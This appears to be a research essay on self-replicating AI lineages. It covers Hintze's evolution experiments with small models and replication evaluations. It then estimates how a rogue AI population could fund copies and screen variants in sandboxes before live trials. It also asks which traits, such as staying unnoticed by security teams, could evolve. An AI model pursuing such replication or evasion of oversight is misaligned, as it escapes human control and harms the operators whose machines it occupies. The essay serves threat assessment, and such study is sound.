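Hintze also gave one lineage a task besides copying itself, a simple video game in which the model moves a paddle to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. The paddle has four sensors with a blind spot between them, so the model must use its memory of earlier readings to tell the blocks apart.

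A string of 64 letters in the genome controls the paddle. Each letter sets the response to one combination of sensor readings and memory. There are 12 possible letters, so there are about $10^{69}$ different controllers. A controller's score is the share of 80 trials it gets right. A random controller scores about 0.47, and the best possible controller without memory scores 0.775.

At each step, the current model wrote 20 offspring. The control program read the 64 letters from each text and played the game with them, without training a model. It then trained the offspring in order of score and stopped at the first one that could produce a viable child.

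Training a model took about 12 TFLOP at first, so training all 20 offspring would have used about 240 TFLOP per step. Pre-screening them with a test that took little compute usually left only a few to train, because most offspring were exact copies of their parent apart from the controller. The test was also perfectly accurate for the goal in this run, since the game score was the fitness itself.

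The lineage scored 0.475 at the start, 0.8 after 8 steps and 0.9 after 41. It produced a perfect controller at step 107, after 1.25 hours on one GPU and about 2,140 scored offspring. It did not need a population, since only one model at a time became a parent.

The lineage also needed its mutations to fall in the controller. Its training procedure therefore changed each controller letter in the training text with a probability of about 1 in 16, which taught the model to make uncertain predictions for those letters but not for the rest of its genome. Offspring had about four changed controller letters on average, and 16 of 20 offspring were otherwise identical to their parent. The language model's changes were no more useful than random ones, since the controller improved about as fast when Hintze ran the same search 30 times with an ordinary program changing it at random.

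Traits that the test didn't measure got worse. At step 2, a mutation in the training code doubled the compute needed to make a copy from 11.5 to 23.1 TFLOP, and it stayed because the score didn't include compute. At step 97, the code that varied the controller letters damaged itself and could no longer write three of the 12 letters. In a separate lineage, the models carried 100 facts that didn't affect selection. After 300 steps, 26 of the fact lines had mutated, and the model answered 84 of the questions instead of all 100.

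A rogue lineage that selected only for copying might lose other abilities in this way, possibly including those that had made it dangerous.

### Populations that mutated their weights

Training every child from scratch takes a lot of compute, so Hintze tried letting a parent copy its own weight file and make small random changes to it, which takes hardly more compute than copying the file alone. The weights are then the genome, and the text the model writes contains both the copying program and the paddle controller.

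Hintze ran 100 populations of 100 models at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations. A model with one more correct trial expected 20 percent more children. The original model had 10,761 weights, which gives the expected share of children with at least one changed weight:

| Chance that a weight changes | Children with a changed weight (%) | Average final accuracy (%) | Best population (%) |
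|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 66 | 57 | 65 |
| 3 in 100,000 | 28 | 59 | 73 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 60 | 77 |
| 3 in 1,000,000 | 3 | 57 | 68 |

All the populations started at 50 percent. A population that lasted 5,000 generations produced half a million children. At a mutation rate of 1 in 100,000, about 50,000 of them had mutated weights. None did as well as the single lineage that scored 2,140 offspring.

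The number of variants tested can't explain this. The single lineage changed its controller and mostly left its copying program alone, whereas a random change to the weights could affect either. The copying program took up 1,430 of the text's 2,030 characters, so most changes that altered the text at all hit the program and broke it. (The two experiments also used different selection rules and wrote the controller in different ways, so this isn't a controlled comparison.)

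At the highest mutation rate, 75 of the 100 populations died out, half of them by about generation 1,300. At the next-highest rate, 12 did. Biologists call this *mutational meltdown*. *The extinction time under mutational meltdown driven by high mutation rates* (Lansch-Justen, Cusseddu and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a build-up of harmful mutations that lowers fitness until the population goes extinct. Doctors may be able to use it against viruses by using drugs that raise the viruses' mutation rate.

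Population size matters for meltdown. In a small population, drift can spread harmful mutations, which lowers fitness and can shrink the population further. *Extinction vortices are driven more by a shortage of beneficial mutations* argues that a second feedback loop is more important. Fewer individuals produce fewer new mutations, so beneficial ones become too rare ("mutational drought"). This is the best argument for taking census size seriously, but more copies help only if each one tests a new variant, as with the rare successors in Harris's model.

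Twelve more populations at the highest mutation rate stopped evolving. In nearly every model, a small error in the text had turned the command that mutates the weights into a comment, so the program copied the weights without changing them. Hintze found that this error had arisen independently in all 12 populations.

The error spread because it gave models a reproductive advantage. If a tenth of ordinary children are not viable, a model that never mutates leaves about 11 percent more viable children than its competitors. With an effective population size near 100, this advantage is far larger than selection needs to overcome drift. Selection favors the models that reproduce best now, even though the population loses its ability to adapt.

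Giving exact copies of a parent a fitness of zero didn't solve the problem. Hintze ran 80 more populations under this rule, and all of them died out. Some melted down, and others ran out of children that differed from their parents.

In Shvartzman and Ram's experiment, the mutation rate also fell, by a factor of 175, to about 0.04 mutations per copy. At that rate, a population of 1,000 still produced about 40 mutated children per generation. Their networks had to relearn copying in every generation and never learned to do it perfectly. Ordinary software can copy files exactly, so a rogue lineage that evolved by accidental mutations might soon stop evolving. A lineage that changed its own code on purpose could keep trying new versions while copying the rest of its files exactly.

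### The cost of teaching a child

The models in these experiments store almost nothing besides their own genome. To test whether a useful language model could reproduce by training a child, Hintze used Qwen3-0.6B-Base, an open model with 0.6 billion weights. It was trained on about 36 trillion tokens of text, which took roughly $10^{23}$ operations. That is over a million times the total compute budget of the 16-generation experiment, so repeating the original training was not feasible.

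Instead, the parent taught its child, a new network with random weights. The parent wrote text on no particular subject, and the child learned to imitate the parent's predictions for each next token. The child also practiced reciting the genome. Qwen3-0.6B is too small to write a working genome itself (the smallest model that had written one was 45 times larger), so Hintze first trained it to recite one.

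With 2 billion tokens of the parent's text, making a child took about two days on an H200, a data-center GPU that rents for $100 to $200 for that time. On an RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card, it took about three days. The child copied its genome well but had lost most of the parent's skills:

| Measure | Parent | Child |
|---|---|---|
| Facts answered, out of 100 | 79 | 28 |
| Attempts at easy programming tasks passed (%) | 81 | 39 |
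| Attempts at medium programming tasks passed (%) | 64 | 14 |
| Attempts at hard programming tasks passed (%) | 34 | 0 |

On seven standard benchmarks, the child kept 36 percent of the parent's advantage over guessing. But 13 of the 16 genomes it wrote in one test were viable, and 11 of those were exact. If selection depended only on reproduction, this child would count as a success.

Hintze didn't follow such a lineage for many generations. One child, which had learned from 800 million tokens, produced a grandchild. The grandchild learned from only 100 million tokens, the amount set in its genome, and none of its offspring were viable.

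The loss of knowledge would probably get worse with each generation. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) shows that, in a simple model, training each generation on its parent's output is mathematically the same as genetic drift. The population size is the number of training samples, not the number of models. If each child learns from $n$ samples, the expected diversity of what the lineage knows is multiplied by $1-1/n$ each generation, and rare knowledge tends to disappear first.

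The child of Qwen3 learned from at least two million samples of up to 1,024 tokens each. If the parent mentions a fact in one of every ten million samples, the chance that two million samples include it is about 18 percent. This estimate is rough, because the child also learned from the probabilities that the parent gave to tokens it didn't write. Still, the measurements fit the general pattern, as the child could correctly answer questions about half of the facts that the parent was most confident about, but only a quarter of the others.

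Gilestro also finds that adding $m$ real samples in every generation keeps about $2m/(2m+1)$ of the original diversity when most of the training text comes from the parent. Ten real samples keep about 95 percent, however many samples come from the parent. But this is an average, and a rare fact survives only if the real samples include it often enough. Hintze's lineages had no source of real text, but a rogue lineage with internet access could download some, so drift alone wouldn't necessarily ruin the lineage.

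Hintze extrapolates that with more teaching, a child that learned from 10 billion tokens would answer 57 of the 100 questions, roughly two thirds of what its parent knows. Its benchmark results might improve much less, because the best-fitting curve levels off at 41 percent of the parent's advantage, although a straight line fits the data as well.

Such a child would take 10 to 16 days to make. A population of 100 would take one RTX 5090 about four and a half years. A hundred rented H200s could produce them in about ten days for $50,000 to $100,000 at the same prices. Sixteen generations would cost $0.8 to $1.6 million and yield very small models, most of them worse than the original.

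Hintze discusses, but did not test, a method that would use less compute. A model could copy its weights exactly and then fine-tune the copy (train it a little further) on a collection of texts inherited from the parent with some changes. The child would start with everything its parent had learned, and each variant would require one fine-tuning run instead of days of teaching. Hintze knows of no system that has inherited, mutated and selected training texts this way, so nobody has measured how well such a lineage would adapt.

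## How many variants a rogue AI lineage could afford to test

Hintze supplied the computers on which the small language models reproduced. A rogue AI lineage would have to find and pay for its own computers. Nobody knows how much it would earn or how many copies it would run, but 2026 prices allow a rough estimate of how many variants it could test.

### What experiments have shown about self-replication

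In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute tested seven frontier models on RepliBench, a set of tasks covering the separate steps of self-replication. No model could do all the steps. The models handled the websites of computing providers well, but struggled to set up copies on new machines and keep access to them.

By May 2026, some models could complete the whole self-replication sequence under easy conditions. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus models succeeded more than 80 percent of the time in some scenarios, where researchers had told them to replicate and deliberately made the target systems vulnerable. That month, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published stress tests of AI agents inside AI companies. According to Wiblin (2026), the agents were still too bad at key parts of a rogue deployment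 to do meaningful damage.

Anthropic's October 2026 warning, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), estimates that small models may be months away from copying themselves across cheaper hardware such as smart ovens and TV boxes. Models with up to 30 billion weights could already do many of the steps, but made mistakes when combining them. A model with 9 billion weights got a language model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. If small models keep improving at their past rate, by the end of 2026 they will match the larger models that can already replicate in simplified tests.

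*Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) describes two of the experiments. In one, the researchers split a model with 26 billion weights across 15 TV boxes that cost about $55 each. In the other, a model had to spread through a simulated network of eight devices. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials.

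Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Linux distribution Rocky Linux, objected that the researchers' software launched the models, that the instructions told them to spread, and that the target machines required no login. Anthropic's paper acknowledges the missing login. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) reports that Anthropic's paper calls the results an upper bound and adds, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator."

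These experiments mostly measure copying, but one result also concerns adaptation. When small models left notes for later copies, success at the setup task rose from 45 percent in the first generation to as much as 84 percent in later ones. The notes are a difference that copies can inherit, so the later copies are variants, and they improved without anyone selecting among them.

### How much a lineage might earn and how many copies it might run

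METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) found no decisive barrier to rogue AIs growing into a population that could do the work of thousands or even millions of people. It considered incomes of hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

*Rogue Replication Timeline*, a fictional scenario that branches off in mid-2026 from the AI forecast "AI 2027", gives more detailed numbers. In it, about 100,000 rogue AIs are running in November 2026 and about a million in early 2027. In a discussion of the scenario, its author puts the maximum at a few million because the models are so large. Most of the rogue AIs try to earn money and spend most of it on more computing power. They can improve themselves only by fine-tuning and writing better scaffolds.

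These populations would be expensive at current prices. The UK's AI Security Institute recently measured how much frontier models cost to run on a very long task, breaking into a simulated company network called Zero Energy. In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) gives a median of $168 and 15.4 hours for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and $429 and 42.6 hours for its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. Each model therefore cost $10 to $11 per hour.

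At $10 an hour, one copy that works around the clock costs $7,200 a month. A hundred thousand copies would cost $720 million a month, or about $8.6 billion a year, and a million would cost ten times that. An income of a few hundred million dollars a year would support a few thousand. The scenario's numbers therefore require much cheaper copies, or copies that are idle most of the time. (A lineage that ran an open-weight model on its own hardware would avoid the developer's profit margin, so $10 an hour may be too high.)

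### The testing budget

A lineage pays for its copies and its tests out of the same income:

$$\text{tests per month} = \frac{(\text{income} - \text{cost of running copies}) \times \text{share spent on tests}}{\text{price per test}}$$

Suppose that running copies takes 80 percent of the income and the lineage spends half of the rest on tests. It then spends a tenth of its income on tests. The share is a guess, and the lineages in the scenario, which put most of their money into growth, might spend less. At $168 for one run of a long task, three different incomes give:

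| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | $10,000 | $200,000 | $20 million |
| Copies at $7,200 a month | 1 | 22 | 2,200 |
| Money for tests | $1,000 | $20,000 | $2 million |
| Test runs at $168 | 6 | 119 | 11,900 |
| Selection intensity with one run per variant | 1.3 | 2.6 | 3.9 |

The large income is 2,000 times the small one, but the selection intensity is only three times as high.

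The last row is also too favorable, because a single run gives little information about a variant. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 runs, so counting successes couldn't distinguish it from a slightly better version. Running time might, but it varied a great deal between runs of the same model. The fastest run took 5.3 hours and cost about $50, roughly a third of the median.

Suppose that luck changes the time of a single run by 50 percent of the average (one standard deviation), while real differences between variants have a standard deviation of only 10 percent. The formula for picking the best of $K$ then gives the best way to divide the runs:

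| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variants tested | 6 | 10 | 150 |
| Runs per variant | 1 | 12 | about 80 |
| Expected gain in speed (%) | 2.5 | 9 | 23 |

The large lineage does best when it tests 150 variants a month, although it could afford to run almost 12,000 once each. It has 2,200 copies, more than ten times the number of variants it tests. The medium lineage has 22 copies and tests 10 variants.

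Income has a larger effect in this version. With 2,000 times the income, the lineage gets about nine times the gain, because it can test more variants and test each one more accurately.

A large lineage also has more reason to test. Suppose a lineage spends $20,000 on testing and finds a change that raises every copy's income by 1 percent. The medium lineage would earn an extra $2,000 a month and recover the cost in ten months, while the large one would earn an extra $200,000 a month and recover it in three days. So a bigger population can support a bigger testing program if its members share their income and adopt each other's improvements.

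### When the budget is computing time

A lineage that ran on other people's devices would not pay for computing, but it would still have a limited amount of it. Saxton gives the model's speed on the 15 TV boxes as 0.39 tokens a second, or about 34,000 tokens a day. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, an ordinary 40-generation run of self-modifying coding agents used 49 million tokens, which would take about four years at that speed.

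This comparison is crude, since a model can usually read tokens faster than it writes them, and the coding agents relied on more capable models. But the difference between hours and years is too large for these factors to explain. A group of 15 boxes could copy itself many times before it finished testing one generation of coding agents.

A million boxes would make about 67,000 such groups. If the groups could divide the work and exchange results, they could process 49 million tokens in about half an hour, so the census size matters here.

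### Sandbox tests before live trials

A live trial runs a variant in the outside world, where it can earn money, lose its machine or attract attention. Such a trial is expensive, so a lineage would probably begin with a sandbox. Suppose it has $20,000 and spends it in three stages:

1. It screens 10,000 variants in a sandbox at $1 each and keeps the best 100.
2. It gives these 100 a longer sandbox test at $50 each and keeps the best five.
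3. It runs the five in live trials at $1,000 each and adopts the best one.

The three stages cost $10,000, $5,000 and $5,000. With the same $20,000, the lineage could instead run 20 live trials on unscreened variants. These prices are invented, except for the $50 figure, which is about what the fastest Zero Energy run cost.

Let live trials measure fitness perfectly, which favors the second plan. The best of 20 random variants is then 1.87 standard deviations above the average. For the three stages, let the $1 screen have an accuracy of 0.5 and the $50 test an accuracy of 0.7:

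- The screen keeps the top 1 percent, an intensity of 2.66. Multiplied by 0.5, this gives a gain of 1.33.
- The survivors are more alike than the original variants, with a standard deviation of 0.88 instead of 1. Among them the longer test has an accuracy of only about 0.65. Keeping 5 of 100 has an intensity of 2.02, so this stage adds 2.02 × 0.65 × 0.88, or about 1.16.
- The last five have a standard deviation of about 0.70. The best of five is 1.16 standard deviations above their average, which adds 0.81.

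The total is 3.3, over three quarters more than the 1.87 from live trials alone. The advantage depends on the accuracy of the sandbox tests:

| Accuracy of the $1 screen | Accuracy of the $50 test | Gain from three stages | Gain from 20 live trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 3.3 | 1.9 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 1.9 |

With poor sandbox tests, the lineage has rejected 9,995 variants almost at random and has only five live trials left.

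Sandbox tests could even favor variants that do worse outside the sandbox. An agent that takes more actions might finish more tasks in a sandbox but be easier to notice outside it. If the two accuracies were −0.1 and −0.2, the gain would fall to about 0.5, because the first two stages would tend to select worse variants and the live trials would have to make up for that.

These figures also assume that the two sandbox tests make independent errors. In practice they would make some of the same errors, because neither contains a real security team, so the second test would add less than the table shows.

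Live trials would also be imperfect. If their accuracy were only 0.5, the 20 live trials would give a gain of 0.9 and the three stages a gain of 2.8. Even the poor sandbox tests in the last row would then be worth using, with a gain of 1.2. Sandboxes are also good at finding variants that don't work at all. If half of the variants were broken, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine's main run, ten of the 20 live trials would be wasted, and the best of the other ten would be only 1.54 standard deviations above the average working variant.

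The $20,000 does not include the cost of making the variants. ELITE made and checked variants for about 10 cents each, so at that price 10,000 variants would add $1,000 to the total. The Darwin Gödel Machine probably spent $70 on making each agent in 2025. At that price, 10,000 variants would cost $700,000, and the plan would be too expensive to carry out. Like this plan, EvalAlloc runs many cheap tests and then a few expensive ones.

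### How much falling prices help

The research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year (*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, 2026). If the price of testing a variant falls at that rate, a lineage that can afford 20 tests today could run 260 for the same money a year later. If the tests are equally accurate, the expected quality of the best variant tested rises from about 1.9 to 2.8 standard deviations above the average.

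So a year of falling prices increases the gain per round by half. After a second year, the lineage could afford 3,380 tests, and the best variant would be about 3.6 standard deviations above the average. The lineage would then be testing 169 times as many variants as it did originally, for slightly less than twice the gain.

A lineage could also use lower prices to run more rounds of testing, as Kaya and Hashemi did when they made each test of a weight change faster. It would need to build on the winner of each round before starting the next. Running more rounds could help much more than testing more variants per round, especially early on, when many improvements are still easy to find.

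Live trials would become cheaper more slowly than sandbox tests. Lower token prices don't shorten the wait to see whether a server owner notices a variant on the electricity bill, and testing whether a variant lasts six months still takes six months. If the sandbox tests in the three-stage plan became 13 times cheaper but live trials did not, the lineage could screen 130,000 variants, give 1,300 of them the longer test, and still run five live trials. The gain would rise from 3.3 to 3.8 with the more accurate sandbox tests, and from 1.8 to 2.0 with the poor ones.

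### Improvements that others pay for

A lineage can adopt improvements that others have developed. In *Rogue Replication Timeline*, a stronger model called Agent-2 becomes available in early 2027 to anyone with enough computing power, and most of the existing rogue AIs are soon running it. An AI company has already paid to train and test it, so the rogue AIs only have to check that it works for their purposes, which might take a handful of tests.

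Anthropic's forecast for small models relies on the same kind of progress. Zhou and Freeman expect open-weight models to become able to replicate because developers keep releasing better ones, and they don't assume that a rogue lineage improves them.

A lineage with almost no testing budget could become much more capable in a month by switching to a new model, which seriously limits the thesis that the cost of testing constrains its evolution. Its own tests would still determine how fast it learned things that no company trains for, such as how to keep running on a particular kind of machine. It is also unclear whether such a switch means the old lineage has adapted or another has replaced it, since the new model inherits at most the notes and the scaffold.

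### If every live copy is a test

The best argument for using census size is that a lineage's copies are running anyway. If they differ, each one tests its own variant by surviving or failing, without using extra resources. As in Hintze's populations, reproduction is the test, so the lineage needs no proxy for fitness.

Suppose 100,000 copies carry 100 different variants, with 1,000 copies of each. On average a copy has a 90 percent chance of lasting a month, and the true chance varies between variants with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. For a single copy, luck has a standard deviation of 30 points, which would hide such differences completely. Averaged over 1,000 copies, it falls to 0.95 points, and the accuracy is 0.90. If the lineage gives every machine the variant with the best record, the gain is

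$$2.51 \times 0.90 \times 2 \approx 4.5 \text{ points}$$

in one month. With 1,000 copies in all, the best it can do is test about ten variants on 100 copies each, for a gain of 1.7 points. The larger population adapts more than two and a half times as fast, and its testing bill is still zero.

So the number of copies can matter. If copies that run for other reasons also serve as tests, testing uses up only what the lineage spends or loses beyond its normal running costs. A large population then has a large testing budget. In this example, though, the lineage tests 100 variants, not 100,000. The other 99,900 copies make the comparison more accurate.

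Such tests would be less useful than calculated, for several reasons. One is that bad variants reduce the number of copies in the lineage. Suppose the average variant is 2 points worse than its parent. If the lineage tests on all 100,000 copies, it loses about 2,000 extra copies in a month, and the winner is only 2.5 points better than the parent instead of 4.5. In the population of 1,000, the winner would on average be 0.3 points worse than the parent. The larger population could limit its losses by testing on a tenth of its copies, but the winner would then be only about 3.2 points better than the average variant and 1.2 points better than the parent.

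A badly behaved variant could also lead a security team to other copies, and the lineage would then lose those copies as well as the one being tested, whichever variants they carry.

Another problem is how long trials take. Nolan reports Anthropic's estimate that the number of infected devices would double every few days. With a doubling time of three days, one copy could become a million in 60 days. If a trial has to run for six months to show whether a variant goes unnoticed, the lineage will have grown enormously before it gets its first result.

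This doesn't apply to every trait. A copy quickly finds out whether it has set up a model on a new device. Anthropic's experiment with notes is good evidence for the objection here, because ordinary attempts at the task gave later copies something to learn from. Skills with quick, clear results might therefore improve fast in a live population, while the ability to stay hidden for a long time improves slowly.

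A single outside event can also affect many copies at once. If all 1,000 copies of one variant use the same computing provider and the provider closes their accounts, the lineage has observed one event, not 1,000. It could avoid this problem by spreading every variant over the same set of providers, so that a closure affects all variants equally, much as shared test questions make scaffolds easier to compare, but this would require planning and records.

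To learn from live copies, a lineage has to know which of their differences can be inherited. If one copy runs on a neglected server and another on a closely watched one, the first will last longer, but its descendants on other servers won't inherit that advantage. A deleted copy also can't record the mistake that got it deleted, so the remaining notes come mostly from copies that survived, some only by luck.

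Natural selection still works without shared records, but it is slow when variants' survival rates differ only slightly. By the Price equation, the gain in average survival equals the variance of the survival rates divided by their average. Here that is 4/90, or about 0.04 points a month, compared with 4.5 points for a lineage that pools its results.

The strength of the objection therefore depends on whether the copies cooperate. In *Rogue Replication Timeline*, about 70 percent of the 100,000 rogue AIs in November 2026 exist to earn money, often for the people who deployed them, and 20 percent work on cyberwarfare. These AIs have little reason to share test results. If the population split into 1,000 separate groups of 100 copies, each group could gain about 0.7 points a month by picking its best variant, even though there were still 100,000 copies in total.

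### Breeders and ecosystems

Biologists and philosophers disagree about which kind of evolution AI will undergo. In April 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguished two scenarios in the journal PNAS. In the breeder scenario, people choose which AI systems reproduce, as dairy breeders choose bulls. In the ecosystem scenario, AI systems reproduce and compete without anyone choosing among them.

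The philosopher Maarten Boudry replied in the same journal in July. Boudry and Simon Friederich had already argued in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024) that AI development resembles domestication. People select AI systems for a purpose and can favor obedience, so competition between systems needn't make them selfish. They made an exception for AIs that "go feral" and reproduce without human supervision, and agreed that such AIs could be very dangerous.

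A rogue lineage is that exception, but it could act as its own breeder, deliberately making variants, testing them and keeping the best, instead of evolving like a wild population. The comparison with domestication then shows how it could adapt quickly, but gives no reason to expect it to obey people, because it would choose traits for its own purposes. It would also have to supply the resources for these tests, so the budget formula applies to it directly.

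In an ecosystem of independent rogue AIs, a useful change can spread without anyone running a testing program or noticing that the change is useful. Small improvements would spread slowly, as the gain of 0.04 points a month shows, but large ones would spread quickly. Suppose one copy in 100,000 carries a change that lets it double every three days, while the others double every six. The ratio of its descendants to the other copies then doubles every six days, and its descendants make up half the population after about 100 days.

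Such a change has to arise first, and more copies shorten that wait only if they try different things.
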